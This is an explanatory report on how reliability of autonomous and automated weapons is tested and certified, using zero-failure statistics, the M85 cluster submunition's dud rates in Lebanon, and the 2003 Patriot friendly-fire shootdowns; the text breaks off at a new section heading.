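# Testing and certifying the reliability of autonomous weapons

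## What military testing measures and how reliability is calculated

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Armed forces test these weapons before fielding them, as they do rifles and missiles, to learn whether they work often enough to be useful and fail safely enough for people nearby. The main concern with an artillery shell is whether it detonates, but an autonomous weapon also chooses what to attack, so its tests have to cover target selection as well as detonation.

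Military testing has two main stages. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults while the design can still change, and check that the weapon meets its specification. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic conditions to see whether it works. A responsible authority then certifies the weapon by formally finding that the evidence is sufficient to field it for a stated use. Much of that evidence is a reliability figure, whose accuracy depends on the quality of the trials used to calculate it.

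### From specification to fielding

*DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets out the US Department of Defense's rules for the operational stage of testing. The programme manager, the official who runs the weapon's development, sets up a test team at the start of the programme. The team includes future users, intelligence staff, safety officers and specialists in statistics and AI, who help draft measurable requirements. For example, they might replace "identifies hostile vehicles reliably" with "correctly identifies a tank at two kilometres in daylight in at least 90% of encounters, shown at 80% confidence". The team also writes a master plan that specifies the test data needed for each upcoming decision.

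The contractor tests its own product, and government developmental testers start with components and work up to the complete weapon. They try to introduce some battlefield realism early, because a redesign costs less then.

In each military department, a separate operational test agency runs operational testing and answers to the head of its service, not to the programme manager. The agency must test weapons built as the factory will build them, with trained operators, against realistic targets and threats that include jamming and cyberattack. The contractor's staff may take part only as far as they would support the weapon in war. Otherwise, an engineer who knows which settings to avoid could make a fragile system look reliable.

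The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, provides a further check above the agencies. In an August 2026 letter quoted in Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, two members of Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, said the office was created because M-16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed its tests. The Director keeps a list of programmes under oversight, approves their test plans before testing starts, and analyses the data separately from the agency. A major programme may not go beyond low-rate production until the Secretary of Defense and Congress have received the Director's report. However, the Director only reports and recommends. Another official, the milestone decision authority, decides whether to produce or field the weapon. Weapons with autonomous functions also need a legal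 review and, in many cases, senior approval under Directive 3000.09.

Test rules centred on a trained operator only partly suit autonomous weapons. The Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense) describes removing human operators as a novel challenge that requires repeated evaluation as the systems grow more capable. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets separate procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Troops still decide where and when to switch such a weapon on, so tests should cover those decisions too.

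Programmes on the "middle tier" path, which Congress meant for rapid prototyping and fielding, hold an operational demonstration instead of the full initial operational test that a major programme would hold. They also receive little independent scrutiny. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which summarises an audit by Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the Director's oversight list held 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts in February 2026. The whole list had shrunk from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, and an order of May 2025 had cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, though some were later restored. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation, and the GAO identified a risk of undocumented faults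 but did not confirm any cases.

Outsiders will find the testing harder to check from now on. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Director's findings will no longer be public. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the officials in charge of a new autonomous-weapons initiative wrote in October 2026 that competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems are scaled up. Combat can provide good evidence of reliability if someone counts the trials and records the failures.

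### The zero-failure test

Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required of it for a stated time under stated conditions. For a weapon, those conditions are its operational profile, the mix of targets, civilians, weather, terrain and enemy action that it will meet in use. To score a trial, the tester must also know what the target really was (the ground truth) from a source independent of the weapon's own classification.

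Testers cannot observe reliability directly, so they use a finite number of passes and failures to calculate a lower bound, such as "at least 90%". A 95% confidence level means that the method used to calculate the bound gives a correct one 95% of the time.

The simplest test plan is to run n trials and accept the weapon only if every one of them passes. Suppose that the true reliability is R. One trial passes with probability R, and n independent trials all pass with probability R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. A weapon worse than R passes them all less often still. If the tester wants confidence C, a weapon at or below R may slip through at most a fraction 1 − C of the time:

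Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Since R is less than 1, ln(R) is negative, and dividing by it turns the inequality round:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To demonstrate 90% reliability at 80% confidence, a tester needs 16 trials without a failure. The ratio of ln(0.2) to ln(0.9) is 15.3, which is rounded up to the next whole trial. For 99.9% reliability at 95% confidence, the ratio of ln(0.05) to ln(0.999) is 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 trials without a failure.

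A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer at 95% confidence. The logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for a small failure rate F, the logarithm of 1 − F is very close to −F, so n is about 3/F. Conversely, n trials without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so 300 such trials support a claim that it is under about 1%.

Eighty per cent confidence means that a weapon of exactly 90% reliability would pass all 16 trials less than 20% of the time (18.5%). It does not mean there is an 80% chance that this particular weapon is at least 90% reliable. The plan also often rejects good weapons, since one with a true reliability of 95% would pass all 16 trials only 44% of the time. Statisticians call the chance of rejecting a good system the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. Sixteen trials are too few to keep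 both low.

Demonstrating 90% reliability with 80% confidence takes 16 trials if the plan allows no failures and 29 if it allows one. The tester has to fix the number of allowed failures beforehand. A maker who fails, adjusts the weapon and retests until a batch of 16 has no failures is more likely to pass by chance. If the adjustments achieve nothing, a weapon with exactly 90% reliability will pass at least one of three batches 46% of the time, and a certificate that reports only the successful batch will badly overstate the evidence.

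### Failures too rare to test for

The lower the tolerable failure rate, the longer testers must run a system to show that it meets that rate. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) is the classic statement of this problem. Butler and Finelli worked at NASA, where designers of flight-critical computers wanted a failure probability of around one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which means one failure in ten billion hours on average. A tester with a single copy of such a system would expect to wait about 1.14 million years to see one failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years.

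Butler and Finelli then ruled out two apparent ways around the problem. The first is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. Even if that trend continued perfectly, engineers would have to remove 23 faults before the program met the one-in-a-billion standard, and the last would take about 340,000 years of running to appear. The second is to have several teams write the program separately and have the system take a vote among the versions. The reliability calculation holds only if the versions fail independently, but in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions run on a million inputs failed together far more often than independence predicts. Two image classifiers trained on similar pictures may also fail together when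 a weapon uses them to check each other.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure formula to deaths involving self-driving cars. In the United States, about 1.09 people die per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would require counting actual deaths over 8.8 billion miles. When the study came out in April 2016, the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million autonomous miles, Paddock told Fortune (2016). Reported injuries are far more common than deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars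 have no higher an injury rate. Because rarer failures take more miles to test for, it takes longer to prove that a safer system is safe.

Testers can gather enough evidence on a test range to support a claim that a missile works 90% or even 99% of the time, and no one requires missiles to work 999,999,999 times in a billion. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), written from Britain's defence laboratory, argued that testers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* judged the levels that science can justify "relatively modest". The difficulty with autonomous weapons is testing for failures that must be very rare, above all attacks on civilians.

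Butler and Finelli's calculation leaves an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and can be tested quickly. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so even a tiny error rate per input adds up. A system that receives one input a month, and that testers can exercise in a tenth of a second per input, would need only about 16 days of testing to reach the same standard. Butler and Finelli set such systems aside as outside their subject. A weapon's decision to attack is roughly this kind of rare event, and a developer can replay millions of recorded or simulated scenes to the targeting software overnight. Running enough trials is then no longer the obstacle, and the value of the testing depends on whether the scenes resemble war and whether anyone knows the right answer to each of them.

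### Where the assumptions give way

The zero-failure formula assumes that the trials are independent, the test conditions match those of use, the system stays the same, and the tester knows the correct outcome of each trial. Tests on a batch of fuzes come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but all four are harder to meet for a weapon that selects its own targets.

Test results are less independent for software than for hardware because software does not wear out. When a fuze fails, the next one off the production line may well work. But if a classifier mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher, every copy of the weapon will make the same mistake every time it meets that tractor. The randomness comes from the situations the weapon meets, so testers have to sample situations. Suppose a test team flies ten passes over each of 16 scenes and all 160 succeed. If passes over the same scene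 nearly always give the same result, the team has roughly 16 independent trials and can claim 90% reliability at 80% confidence. Treating all 160 passes as independent would raise the claim to about 99% at the same confidence.

Ensuring that tests match conditions of use is even harder. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls comprehensive testing "no longer feasible" for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can alter the output and the space of possible inputs is so large. Ten conditions, such as light, range, angle and camouflage, with five settings each, make about 9.8 million combinations, and 2,995 trials would cover about one in 3,300 of them. With ordinary machinery, engineers can often assume that performance between two tested points lies between the two results, but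 the difficulties the guidebook lists give little support for assuming this about AI components.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it meets in use. It can sharply reduce accuracy, as it did in a US Air Force experiment that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental target-recognition program performed well on data from one sensor, which looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right about 25% of the time, while its confidence was about 90%. Simpson blamed the training data.

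That "confidence" is a score that the software attaches to its own output. It is unrelated to the confidence level of a test, and in this case it did not indicate that conditions had changed. A rule to attack only above, say, 80% confidence would have offered little protection. Simpson did not say how many images lay behind the 25%, and since the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, his account does not show which change caused the problem. The figure is five years old and comes from one experimental program, so it is no guide to the accuracy of current systems. It does illustrate that a score earned under one set of conditions may not carry over to another, a problem that newer software can also have.

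Milder shifts occur without any change of sensor. Maven, the US military's system for picking out objects in imagery, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall, against 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Military Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. The overall figure therefore depends on how much bad weather the sample contained, and a unit fighting through a northern winter should expect lower accuracy. An enemy can also reduce accuracy deliberately. Once it learns which disguise defeats the classifier, that disguise changes from rare to common in the operational profile.

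A reliability figure applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Developers retrain and patch AI software far more often than manufacturers redesign a shell, and the guidebook lists rapid changes of configuration among the things that prevent testers from generalising from a particular result. Under a strict reading, testers would have to restart the count of failure-free trials after every update. The Department of Defense instruction is less strict. It encourages statistical methods that carry earlier data forward, requires a plan for retesting after changes, and obliges the programme manager to set triggers, such as elapsed time or a new mission, for checking whether performance has drifted. Carrying data forward is sensible when a patch doesn't change the targeting software, but after retraining, testers have no formula for how much weight to give the old trials and must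 use their judgement.

Monitoring practice also seems to lag behind the rules. The GAO surveyed officials on ten military AI projects in 2026, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after fielding, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of those projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain the uncertainty.

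Testers can score a result only if they know the right answer. That is easy to establish when the question is whether a warhead exploded, and fairly easy for target identification on a test range, because the staff parked the vehicles themselves. It is harder in combat, where the strike may destroy the evidence and an operator who reports a hit may only be repeating what the weapon's own display showed. Recorded imagery can also mislead, because people labelled it. If they could not tell a water tanker from a fuel tanker in a grainy frame, the weapon is counted as correct when its answer matches their guess.

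### What counts as a success

The formula works with any definition of success, so a reader of a test report has to find out which one the testers used. "Reliability" can mean four different things.

| What the test scores | One trial | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware works | A launch, a flight, a detonation | Instruments and inspection |
| The target is correctly identified | An encounter with a vehicle or person | Range staff who know what they placed there |
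| The attack is lawful | An encounter with a stated mission and civilians nearby | Legal advisers, who may disagree |
| The weapon stops when it should | An abort order, a lost link, a target that surrenders | A stopping rule written before the test |

A high score on one measure is weak evidence of a high score on the others. A munition can fly accurately to the wrong target, such as a school bus. It can also identify a tank correctly and still make an unlawful attack, if the tank stands beside a crowded clinic. The rule of distinction forbids attacking civilians, and the rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain. Judging proportionality depends on what the commander hopes to achieve, which a camera cannot detect. A failure on one measure can also prevent harm from a failure on another. For example, a dud that lands on the wrong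 house counts as a hardware failure even though it saves a life. If an acceptable attack requires success on all four measures, and each has a 95% success rate, the overall success rate is only about 81%, assuming that the failures are independent.

Traditional testing terms do not separate these things well. The Department of Defense instruction lists reliability under "suitability", along with maintenance and logistics, and mission success under "effectiveness". Collateral damage means damage beyond the boundary of the intended target. That definition does not clearly cover an unintended engagement, which is an attack on a person or object that the commander or operator did not intend to attack. If a weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and hits it squarely, the damage falls inside the boundary of the target the weapon selected.

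In target identification, a single accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose a drone attacks 98% of the tanks it meets and 2% of the civilian trucks, and its makers test it on equal numbers of each. If an army then sends it to watch a road where tanks are scarce, civilian trucks will make up a much larger share of the vehicles it attacks than they did in the test.

| | Test range | Road in use |
|---|---|---|
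| Tanks encountered | 500 | 20 |
| Civilian trucks encountered | 500 | 980 |
| Tanks attacked | 490 | about 20 |
| Civilian trucks attacked | 10 | about 20 |
| Overall accuracy | 98% | 98% |
| Share of attacks that hit civilians | 2% | 50% |

The drone and its accuracy are unchanged, yet on the road half of its attacks hit civilians. Accuracy combines two errors with very different consequences, sparing a tank and striking a civilian truck. A drone that never attacked anything would be useless, but it would also score 98% on this road. Testers can avoid these problems by using a confusion matrix, a table that compares what each object was with what the system identified it as. The matrix gives a separate rate for each kind of error, and testers can combine those rates with the operational profile to calculate the expected number of civilian trucks attacked.

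No number of trials against tanks can show how often the drone attacks civilian trucks, so that rate needs its own trials. Suppose the makers improve the drone until it attacks none of the 500 trucks on the range. By the rule of three, this result shows with 95% confidence that the false-attack rate is below 0.6%, which would still allow almost six attacks on civilian trucks on a road with 980 of them. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take 2,995 encounters with civilian vehicles and no attacks. Those encounters would have to be independent and drawn from traffic like that on the road, with ambulances, tractors and school buses in their actual proportions. Even then, the bound would allow about one attack for every 980 civilian trucks that pass.

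## Submunitions that failed more often in war than in tests

A fuze is one of the easiest parts of a weapon to test, and testers can fire thousands of them. Several governments concluded from such tests that the M85, an Israeli artillery submunition, would fail about 1% of the time. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, investigators searched places where M85s had landed and found failure rates of around 10%.

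A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, known as submunitions or bomblets. Those that fail to explode, called duds, can kill people years later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019), some manufacturers claimed failure rates of 2% to 5%, while mine clearance specialists frequently reported 10% to 30%. The designers of the M85 bomblet tried to prevent duds by adding a second mechanism to destroy any bomblet that failed to explode on landing.

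### How the fuze works

*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) is the main study of the weapon. King is a former British Army bomb disposal officer, Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears unexploded weapons and supports a ban on cluster munitions.

The 155 mm shell they studied carries 49 bomblets, each weighing about 300 grams. A timer opens the shell 400 to 600 metres above the ground, and a small charge pushes the spinning bomblets out of the back. A ribbon on each bomblet unfurls and drags in the air, which unscrews the striker. The spin can then throw a small slide across the fuze, bringing the detonator into line beneath the striker. This arms the bomblet and lights a slow-burning delay. When the bomblet lands, the striker hits the detonator. If that fails, the delay should fire the detonator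 about five to seven seconds after landing.

The backup depends heavily on the main fuze. If the slide jams, neither mechanism can work, and both use the same detonator, so one faulty part can disable both.

### What the tests found

British forces fired 102,802 M85s in Iraq in 2003, and the Ministry of Defence said that commanders had assumed a failure rate of 0.74%. Acceptance tests had produced the same rate. In 2005, a trial of the British stock on a Norwegian range found a failure rate of 2.3%. The ministry then pooled the two sets of results and reported 1.9%.

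Norway ran a larger trial of its own stock in 2006. Gunners fired 192 shells, containing 9,408 bomblets, at a flat field of sand and gravel where acoustic and optical sensors recorded each explosion. Of the bomblets, 104 (1.11%) were duds. If the bomblets failed independently, this result shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate under those conditions was below about 1.3%.

The Norwegians learned much less from the trial about the self-destruct mechanism. Impact fuzes work well on hard gravel, so this backup was rarely needed. It set off only 26 bomblets and failed to set off another nine that had armed. It therefore worked in 74% of 35 cases, which agrees with the 70% to 80% found in earlier Norwegian tests. The other 95 duds had never armed, so the backup could not have helped. Without it, the overall failure rate would have been 1.38%.

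Any backup that acts only when the main system fails has this problem. The zero-failure formula requires 299 activations without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the self-destruct mechanism works at least 99% of the time. At the rate seen in Norway, testers would have to fire about 80,000 bomblets to get that many activations. They could get them with fewer bomblets by firing at soft ground or disabling the impact fuze on purpose.

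### Counting duds in Lebanon

The Israeli army did not release data on where it had fired M85s or how many, so King and colleagues had to work out the numbers of both duds and bomblets fired. They examined six strike sites in detail. At four of them, a specially trained clearance team searched the surface and the top 20 centimetres of soil, and recorded the position and condition of each dud.

To estimate how many bomblets had landed, the investigators looked for empty shell casings, craters and the units that fall from the base of each shell when it opens. Each shell of this type held 49 bomblets. At the first site they found evidence of three or four shells and assumed four, which lowers the estimated failure rate. They also left out three duds that the Lebanese army said it had removed, because they could not verify where the duds had been. At three of the six sites, they found too little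 evidence to calculate a rate.

| Where the M85s landed | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian range, 2006, lower propellant charge | 6,272 | 58 | 0.92% |
| Norwegian range, 2006, higher propellant charge | 3,136 | 46 | 1.47% |
| Lebanon, first site near Aytarun | at most 196 | at least 19 | at least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, second site near Aytarun | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, Bafliyah | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

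These rates cover only shells that opened normally. At Bafliyah, three more shells hit the ground unopened or opened too low, leaving 43 duds among their 147 bomblets. King and colleagues excluded them because they were studying the bomblet, not the shell. But a farmer returning to the field has to deal with every dud, whatever caused it, and counting all four shells gives a failure rate of 25%.

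The sample has two weaknesses. The three rates come from at most eight shells, and bomblets from the same shell share the same spin and land on much the same ground, so the 392 bomblets provide far fewer than 392 independent trials. The sites also came from a list of places where someone had reported unexploded bomblets, so the list would have omitted any strike that left no duds, as King and colleagues acknowledge.

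For these reasons, 10% may be too high as an average for all the M85s fired into Lebanon, which the study did not set out to calculate. But a true rate of 1% is much harder to reconcile with the findings. At that rate, if failures were independent, about one normally opened shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds. Britain fired only 2,098 shells carrying M85s in the whole Iraq campaign. Anecdotal evidence from that British campaign also suggests a rate above 1%. A Norwegian bomb disposal expert recalled usually finding two or three duds per shell and sometimes four, which would be 4% to 8%.

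### Why the rates differed

Soft ground, snow and thick vegetation can cushion a bomblet's landing so that the striker never hits the detonator. Ribbons catch in branches, old explosives degrade, and tired crews set timers wrongly. But most of these factors were mild in Lebanon, where the ground was mainly hard and lightly vegetated, the ammunition had been well stored, and professional gunners were firing from home territory without being shelled in return. King and colleagues therefore expected worse results elsewhere.

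Trees may account for a few of the duds. In Lebanon, many bomblets caught in olive trees. Norwegian testers had earlier planted spruces on their range, found that no bomblets caught in them, and concluded that vegetation made no difference.

The propellant charge probably explains more. A stronger charge makes the shell spin faster, and the bomblets, which sit inside one another like stacked cups, scrape against each other as they leave. This can crimp the fuze and jam the slide. In Norway, the dud rate rose when shells spun faster than about 160 turns a second. Israeli guns with longer barrels can fire the same kind of shell faster than the Norwegian guns could, but King and colleagues did not know which charges the Israelis had used.

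Jammed slides are only part of the explanation, because about half of the duds from normally opened shells in Lebanon were fully armed, compared with fewer than one in ten in the Norwegian trial. The rate of unarmed duds was roughly five times higher in Lebanon than in Norway, and the rate of armed duds roughly 50 times higher. An armed dud on hard ground suggests a faulty detonator or other explosive part. The bomblets found in Lebanon dated from 1990 and were about 16 years old when fired, while those in the Norwegian trial were eight or nine. King and colleagues thought this difference too small to matter much. But they also note that the burning delay ages faster than other parts, so the high number of armed duds is a reason to give age more weight than they did. A poor production batch could have had the same effect.

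### How makers and users defended the figure

Some defenders of the M85 argued that nobody could calculate a failure rate without the Israeli army's firing data. That is a fair objection to a precise average, but the remains of the shells are reasonable evidence of the failure rate at a single site. Switzerland and some other owners said they had modified their versions. King and colleagues replied that small design changes would not affect most causes of failure.

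The manufacturer, Israel Military Industries, relied on a different measure, which counted only armed duds. In a letter to an Australian Senate committee in February 2007, ten months before the study came out, it gave the M85 a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%. It compared this with rates of 20% to 40% for American bomblets, but those rates apparently covered duds of every kind.

Norwegian researchers then tested whether unarmed duds were safe. They put 93 unarmed M85s from the 2006 trial into cement mixers for up to 30 minutes each to imitate rough handling and transport. Eighteen exploded, though the researchers had expected none to. Even by the manufacturer's measure, the failure rate in Lebanon was around 5%.

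A low published dud rate can also change how soldiers use a weapon. Human Rights Watch, which King and colleagues quote, argued that the promise of few duds had "lulled" British forces in Iraq into taking less care.

### The CBU-105 and its sensors

The CBU-105 Sensor Fuzed Weapon is an American bomb whose submunitions search for vehicles. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against cluster munitions, uses a datasheet from the manufacturer, Textron, to describe how it works. The bomb releases ten canisters, each of which releases four submunitions called skeets, 40 in all. A skeet explodes above the ground and fires a jet of metal downward.

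The US government claimed a failure rate below 1%. Truthout's *Meet the US Firm Whose Internationally Banned Cluster Bombs Are Killing Civilians* quotes Textron's information sheet, which described two self-destruct modes and a timer that disables any skeet still unexploded, "leaving a clean battlefield".

A Saudi-led coalition used the weapon in Yemen. Human Rights Watch's *Yemen* (2016) reports at least three attacks, between April 2015 and February 2016, that left canisters on the ground with skeets still attached. The skeets had either failed to leave the canister or failed to explode.

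These finds do not give a failure rate, because the investigators did not know how many skeets had worked across all the attacks. But if one canister fails to release its four skeets, that alone equals all the failures a 1% limit allows in ten bombs. Skeets can therefore fail in groups. A tester who treated them as independent could collect the 299 successes needed to support a 1% claim, at 95% confidence, from eight bombs. If the canister is the part that fails, the tester needs 299 canisters, or 30 bombs. King and colleagues thought that live trials large enough to be statistically useful would be prohibitively expensive for weapons of this type.

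### The American 1% rule

In June 2008, the US Department of Defense adopted a rule that cluster munitions used after 2018 must leave less than 1% of their submunitions unexploded on the battlefield. Commanders could not waive the rule. Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017) says the rule would have removed all but a tiny fraction of these weapons from the active stockpile.

The rule limited failures on the battlefield, but the evidence of compliance would normally come from test ranges. Norway had set itself a similar limit in 2004, which was supposed to apply in any terrain and climate. When 1.11% of the submunitions tested from its stock failed on the range in 2006, the government extended a moratorium on using them. That was the right decision if the range result is read strictly, though the submunitions might have failed far more often in a muddy field.

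On 30 November 2017, the Department of Defense abandoned its deadline, 13 months before the rule would have taken full effect. A spokesman quoted in Inside Defense's *DOD to retain stockpiles of 'relatively safe' cluster munitions* said removing the existing stock would have created "a critical capability gap". Senior officials also cited a possible war with North Korea. According to the Congressional Research Service, the new policy lets senior regional commanders approve weapons with failure rates above 1% in extreme situations, and keeps the old stock until enough replacements arrive.

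New purchases must either meet the 1% standard or have "advanced features" that reduce the danger from duds. According to The War Zone's *Here’s What You Need to Know About the US Military’s New Cluster*, a system that disarms or destroys the submunition within 15 minutes is enough. By that description, a weapon could qualify whatever its failure rate if it had a self-destruct mechanism, which the M85 also had.

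The 2017 policy was still the most recent in March 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026). The United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and in February 2026 the press reported a Pentagon deal worth at least $210 million to buy more from an Israeli state-owned manufacturer. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports that by September the United States had disclosed plans for a further transfer to Ukraine.

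Norwegian People's Aid reissued the M85 study in September 2025, after Lithuania left the treaty that bans cluster munitions. In its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), the charity rejects the claim that any submunition can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. It adds that even that rate would have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon, where Israel fired an estimated four million submunitions of all types.

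### Beyond fuzes

The M85's failure rate ranged from under 1% to about 12%, depending on how, where and when it was fired. More shots at the Norwegian range would have given a more precise figure only for new-looking bomblets fired with moderate charges onto flat gravel, which was a small part of the weapon's operational profile. Anyone certifying a weapon therefore needs to know the age of the stock, the firing settings and the type of ground for each figure, and which of these the tests never varied. For a weapon that selects its own targets, the same applies to everything that can change what its sensors detect.

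A dud rate relates only to the harm from submunitions that fail to explode. At least 1,063 people were recorded as killed or injured by cluster munitions in 2025, 946 of them in new attacks and 117 by leftover submunitions, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). Better fuzes would not have protected most of those 946 people. The dud rate also doesn't show whether a sensor chose the right vehicle, because a skeet that destroys a bus is not counted as a dud.

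## Patriot in 2003: an automated system that misidentified aircraft

Patriot is a US Army system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles, and uses a computer to classify the objects its radar detects. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and a US pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked onto his jet.

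### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station on a truck, where two soldiers watch screens. When the radar detects an object, the computer follows it as a "track" and compares its flight profile with stored criteria for each type of threat. The battery also sends a coded radio signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. This exchange is called identification friend or foe (IFF), and a missing reply counts towards a hostile classification. The screen then shows a symbol for the type of object, such as a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

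Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, describes Patriot's two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon system. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

The designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed units not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, units used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because people could not carry out every step of those engagements fast enough. Patriot's apparent success led the Army to rely on the automatic mode from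 then on.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery misidentified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew saw the symbol for one coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

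The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. Patriot's criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a jet starting its descent could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

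Two problems prevented the battery from identifying the aircraft. The Tornado's transponder should have answered an encrypted signal called Mode 4. It passed a check before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it replied to any signal during the mission. Its power supply had probably failed, and the cockpit did not necessarily warn the crew of such a fault. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes at the battery.

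The battery also lacked its own communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely on its own, not that the computer was choosing targets by itself. With a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

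The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats and done little work on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The board also criticised the flight routes, which did not account for the Patriot batteries' locations, and misleading instructions about flying without IFF.

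The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed the rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence. The shot would have passed a test that scored only whether the crew followed procedure.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

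On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked onto a US F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt no one, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. He had mistaken the battery for an enemy one. The battery's crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Patriot never launched a missile, so a count of wrongful launches would omit this incident.

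After the Tornado shootdown, some units put their launchers on standby but left the computer in automatic mode. Patriot could then track and classify targets, but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a chance to recheck each target before firing. This precaution contributed to another shootdown near Karbala on 2 April.

In Hawley's account, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, an officer supervising several batteries, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted them to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor approached the supposed missile, it switched on its seeker, which found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

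Central Command's account was different, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In that version, a battery and the command centre both mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile. A second battery reported the same missile and concluded that it was the target. Each report made the operators more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch. But the batteries' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because similar batteries can make the same mistake for the same reason, like the program versions that failed together in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

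Testers need separate tests for the two accounts, because one points to the misclassification of a real aircraft and the other to a false track followed by a misunderstood order. The evidence may be too thin to settle which account is right. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, reported that none of the battalion's data recorders were working. He had been embedded with the battalion before the shootdown, but relied partly on unnamed sources for what happened that night.

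### Two errors in two million observations

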